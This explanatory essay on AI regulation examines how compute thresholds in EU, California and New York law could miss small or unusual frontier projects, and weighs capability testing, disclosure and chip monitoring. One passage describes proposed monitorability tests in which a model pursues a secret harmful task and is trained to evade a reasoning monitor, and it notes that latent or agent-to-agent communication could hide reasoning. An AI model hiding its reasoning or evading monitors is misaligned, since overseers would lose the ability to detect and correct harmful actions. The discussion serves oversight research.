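Ideally, a regulator would act on what a model can do, but people may not understand its full range of abilities until it is on the market, according to *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the EU's AI Act. The recital calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas benchmark scores exist only afterward. At six operations per parameter per token, a language model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text needs about $10^{25}$ operations. With the current recipe, more compute has usually produced a more capable model, so the estimate gives a rough early warning. Compute is also a simple measure, and outsiders can partly check it from a developer's chips and electricity use.

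### The triggers

The EU has two levels of duties for providers of AI models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Its provider must document how the model works, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

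The second level is for models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP belongs in this level. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. It can also try to persuade the Commission that the model is not dangerous enough to qualify. The Commission can add a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

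California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including any later fine-tuning and RL. Every developer of such a model must publish a basic report when it releases one, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not mislead people about catastrophic risks. Only a "large" developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish and follow a safety framework and send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to the state.

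The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. Only large developers face fines for missing reports or false statements, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

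| Rule | Compute trigger | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | About $10^{23}$, as a guide | None | In force |
| EU, systemic risk | $10^{25}$, or designation | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | $500 million, for the heavier duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ | $500 million, for the heavier duties | Signed; starts on 1 January 2027 |

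The EU's duties for AI model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override such state laws for three years.

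The revenue test leaves a gap even without any new algorithm. At Greenblatt's 2025 price for computing, $10^{26}$ operations cost about $67 million, so a startup that had raised a billion dollars could pay for about 15 such runs before it sold anything. Without revenue, it would have only the lighter duties, and it wouldn't have to publish the basic report until it made a model available to others. Several of the best-funded developers of new designs are in roughly this position, with no product yet.

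### What a small training run would owe

A run of $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, Greenblatt's estimate for a human lifetime of thinking, is about 1/33 of the EU's $10^{25}$ and 1/333 of the American $10^{26}$. A graphics card that performs $10^{14}$ operations a second does far less in two weeks:

$$10^{14}\times 14\times 86{,}400\approx 1.2\times10^{20}$$

That is about 1/83,000 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 1/830,000 of the American one. The table's EU column assumes that the developer offers the model in the EU and that the Commission has not designated it as having systemic risk.

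| Training run | FLOP | Duties in the EU | Duties in California and, from January, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card for two weeks | $1.2\times10^{20}$ | Usually none | None |
| Byrnes's guess for human-level AI | $2\times10^{22}$ | General-purpose duties, if the model is general enough | None |
| One human lifetime | $3\times10^{23}$ | General-purpose duties, if it generates language, images or video | None |
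| A lifetime at a thousandth of the brain's efficiency | $3\times10^{26}$ | Systemic-risk duties as well | Lighter duties, or all of them if revenue exceeds $500 million |

The EU's lower compute threshold is only a guide. The Commission's FAQ says that a model trained with less than $10^{23}$ FLOP can still count if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. An AI that could found and run a company would surely qualify, even if someone had trained it on a gaming graphics card. The Commission could also designate it as a model with systemic risk.

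However, the law applies only to models placed on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as running it to provide a service to customers. But a small team only experimenting would have no duties under these rules, and Byrnes expects the jump to superintelligence to happen at that stage.

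California and New York have no power like the Commission's. A model below $10^{26}$ is not a frontier model there, however capable it is. California's legislators wrote in the law that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary. To satisfy opponents, they removed models below the compute threshold from the bill, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and took away the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

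The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Its recommendations must keep the definitions aimed at models at the frontier and at well-resourced developers. It could recommend a different number, but it isn't required to look for small and unusual projects.

New York also considered a wider rule, which the final law omits. An early State Senate text covered models trained on a frontier model's outputs if their own computing cost more than $5 million, which buys $7.5\times10^{24}$ operations at Greenblatt's price. That clause would have covered some developers who copy the leaders cheaply, but not a developer with an original method.

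### Designs that are hard to count

Some designs fit the legal definitions badly, whatever their size. Laws in California and New York cover only models trained on "a broad data set". A system that learned by trial and error, with no human data, might fall outside that wording even after an enormous training run, though a prosecutor could argue that the system's own experience was a data set. The EU's definition depends on what a model can do, so it would cover such a system more easily.

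Compute thresholds could also miss systems that keep learning. The EU's recital describes cumulative compute as the computation that improves a model "prior to deployment", so a model could be well below the threshold when deployed and do most of its learning afterwards. On unusual hardware, if linked oscillators or random fluctuations in a chip carried out most of a calculation, it would be unclear how many operations to count.

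Changes to somebody else's model are easier to measure, and the EU usually doesn't regulate them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. An outsider could therefore use almost $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP to modify an open model trained with $9\times10^{24}$ FLOP without becoming its provider. Adding latent feedback would probably take far less compute than that, although it could make the model's reasoning much harder to read.

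### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed by a factor of $g$ each year, a capability that now requires $F$ times a developer's budget comes within reach after:

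$$t=\frac{\ln F}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

The table uses the yearly halving that Gundlach and colleagues found and the factors of 20 and 60 from MIRI's paper on catching up. Those factors apply to capabilities that somebody has already demonstrated.

| From | To | Halving each year | Factor of 20 | Factor of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ | $3\times10^{23}$ | 5.1 years | 14 months | 10 months |
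| $10^{26}$ | $3\times10^{23}$ | 8.4 years | 23 months | 17 months |
| $10^{25}$ | $1.2\times10^{20}$ | 16 years | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |

The faster rates may not continue for long, and particularly may not continue until a single graphics card is enough. But even the slowest rate would noticeably weaken a fixed compute limit within a few years.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely, not as a measure of danger. They think other evidence should decide what happens next. This is a good answer to the complaint that many models above the threshold are harmless, since regulators can test those models and clear them. It does much less to address dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them.

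Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but rising budgets push so many ordinary models over it that companies and governments may want to raise it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to an update, and the text in force in late July still set the threshold at $10^{25}$.

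Raising the threshold might be sensible for ordinary language models, as long as the Commission could still find exceptional ones below it. Work on how to find them seems to have fallen behind. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note prioritised the threshold review for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

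### Whether large developers would get there first

Compute thresholds may still be useful even though they become less effective over time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown point out that a better algorithm lets small developers do what only large ones could do before, but also lets large developers go further. New capabilities therefore tend to appear first at the companies with the most compute, which are the ones the laws cover. This gives society some time to prepare before the capabilities spread.

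To see when this works, suppose that a dangerous capability currently requires $10^{27}$ FLOP, that a large laboratory can afford $10^{26}$ and that a small group can afford $3\times10^{23}$. Somebody publishes a discovery that reduces the requirement, and the requirement then halves every year. For simplicity, the budgets stay the same.

| The discovery cuts the requirement by | New requirement | Laboratory can train it | Small group can train it |
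|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | $10^{26}$ | At once | After 8.4 years |
| 100 times | $10^{25}$ | At once | After 5.1 years |
| 1,000 times | $10^{24}$ | At once | After 1.7 years |
| 10,000 times | $10^{23}$ | At once | At once |

The argument holds up well against a hundredfold improvement, which would already be extraordinary. A bigger discovery leaves less time to prepare, and none once the compute required falls below the small group's budget. After that, having more compute no longer determines who reaches the capability first. If the small group also kept its method secret, it could get there before any laboratory, and nobody would have received notice through the laws.

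In the last case, running more copies could help the laboratories defend against an outsider, but it would not give regulators time to prepare.

The dispute over how well the first version would work therefore affects whether the law would cover it. Greenblatt expects early brain-like systems to need about $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP, which is above every threshold described here. Byrnes's estimate of $2\times10^{22}$ is below all of them. If Greenblatt is right, the current compute thresholds are reasonable, and the revenue test is the bigger weakness.

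### Judging capability directly

A law could instead apply to any model that passes certain tests of ability. The EU already allows this in principle, because a model can count as a systemic risk based on benchmarks and other technical tools, even if its training compute is below $10^{25}$ operations. A panel of scientific experts can also alert the Commission to a model that worries them.

Such a rule is closer to what people care about, but applying it takes a lot of staff time. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 people. If a thorough test took four people a month, 36 people who did nothing else could test 108 models a year. That might be enough to test every model above $10^{25}$, but not to search for a dangerous system among the tens of thousands of groups that Byrnes thinks could train one.

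The Commission's criteria for designation could also make an unusual system look unimportant. The list in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* starts with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data and the training compute. The recital adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A model from a small, secret project would score low on most of these, and only its autonomy and tools would indicate the danger.

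Capability tests also make it harder for developers to predict whether a law will apply to them. They can calculate a model's training compute before paying for it, but may learn only after training that the model has passed a capability test. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring tests during training, at least for projects large enough to afford them. For a system that keeps learning, the tests would have to continue after release.

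### Disclosing the architecture

Regulators could also ask developers what they are building, as the EU does to some extent. Developers of general-purpose models must describe the architecture in their technical documentation, which the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can request. This applies to a language model trained with $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP as well as to the largest ones. Free, open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt only if their developers publish the architecture.

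The public learns much less. In California's basic report, a company must give a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, but need not describe its architecture. The company could switch to reasoning that nobody can read without mentioning it there. OpenAI's chief scientist described Astra's depth in September in response to public criticism.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that AI companies publish more about their models, starting with their opaque serial depth. Outside evaluators would check the figures. They could do this without seeing the designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Companies would also publish a policy on designs that allow more hidden reasoning, ideally stating roughly what share of their research staff and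 computing power goes to those designs.

Depth doesn't capture everything, so Redwood also wants companies to test how well people can monitor their models. In one kind of test, a model gets an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and a monitor tries to detect the harmful task by reading the model's reasoning. The testers might start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the instruction, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. Outside experts would see the full results about every six months and run their own experiments.

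The depth figure also doesn't fully capture communication between AI agents. If one model passes some of its internal numbers directly to another, people can't read the message, yet the total depth may rise only slightly. Redwood therefore asks companies to say whether their agents communicate this way. Sheffield and colleagues add that a shallow model trained on a much deeper one's outputs might inherit some of its dangers, so companies should report such training too.

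The proposal covers general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company never releases. This is better than waiting for a product, because it is easier to stop work on an unreadable design before a company depends on it. The main drawback is that companies would reveal some trade secrets. Redwood considers this worthwhile, but a company with a real advance might disagree, and the proposal would not force it to take part.

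This kind of disclosure suits a leading laboratory that moves gradually towards hidden reasoning. It would do little about an obscure group whose system was still far below the frontier. If such a system became superhuman within weeks, as Byrnes thinks possible, then between one report and the next it could pass through the whole range that Redwood wants to cover.

### Monitoring chips

Governments could monitor the hardware instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025 that relies heavily on such monitoring. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Both limits are far stricter than anything in current law.

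Sixteen H100s perform at most about $1.6\times10^{16}$ operations a second. A group could use that many without exceeding the treaty's chip limit, and could do a human lifetime's computation in about seven months and Byrnes's smaller run in two weeks. A run of $3\times10^{26}$ FLOP would take almost 600 years. Chip monitoring would therefore be very effective if the first powerful systems are as inefficient as Greenblatt expects, but would hardly slow their development if Byrnes is right. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says that knowing where the giant data centres are and what code they run would be only marginally helpful.

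A lower limit would cover more small groups, but if it were low enough it would also cover ordinary businesses, universities and people with gaming computers. Inspectors would have to know what all those machines were doing, which would be a serious intrusion to guard against a method that may not exist.

### Restricting research

MIRI's draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. An algorithm that greatly reduced the need for compute would do both. The research restriction is the only one of these measures meant to prevent the discovery itself, and the hardest to justify and enforce.

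Byrnes wants AI development to slow down, but he thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate small experiments and online publication that discussing such regulation is a waste of time. The work needs only a computer and a few chips, and early versions of a dangerous idea might look like any other toy model. He also worries that campaigns against language models could help people trying to replace them with other designs, who can truthfully say that they don't like language models either. A law that burdened only large language models could also help these people if it made other designs more attractive to investors.

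Restrictions would also interfere with safety work. Sapient published the code for its Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which let outsiders find out why the model did well. Researchers need examples of new designs to learn whether their monitoring tools work on them. A licensing system could allow such studies, but officials would have to judge which experiments were safe before anyone knew the results.

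Limiting publication would be less drastic than banning the research. It makes most sense for a complete method that anyone with $200,000 could use, because the method can't be withdrawn once it is online. The case is weaker for earlier work, because published papers are one of the few ways governments and rival laboratories could notice an unusual approach before it became powerful. A ban on publication would leave the discovery known only to its discoverers.
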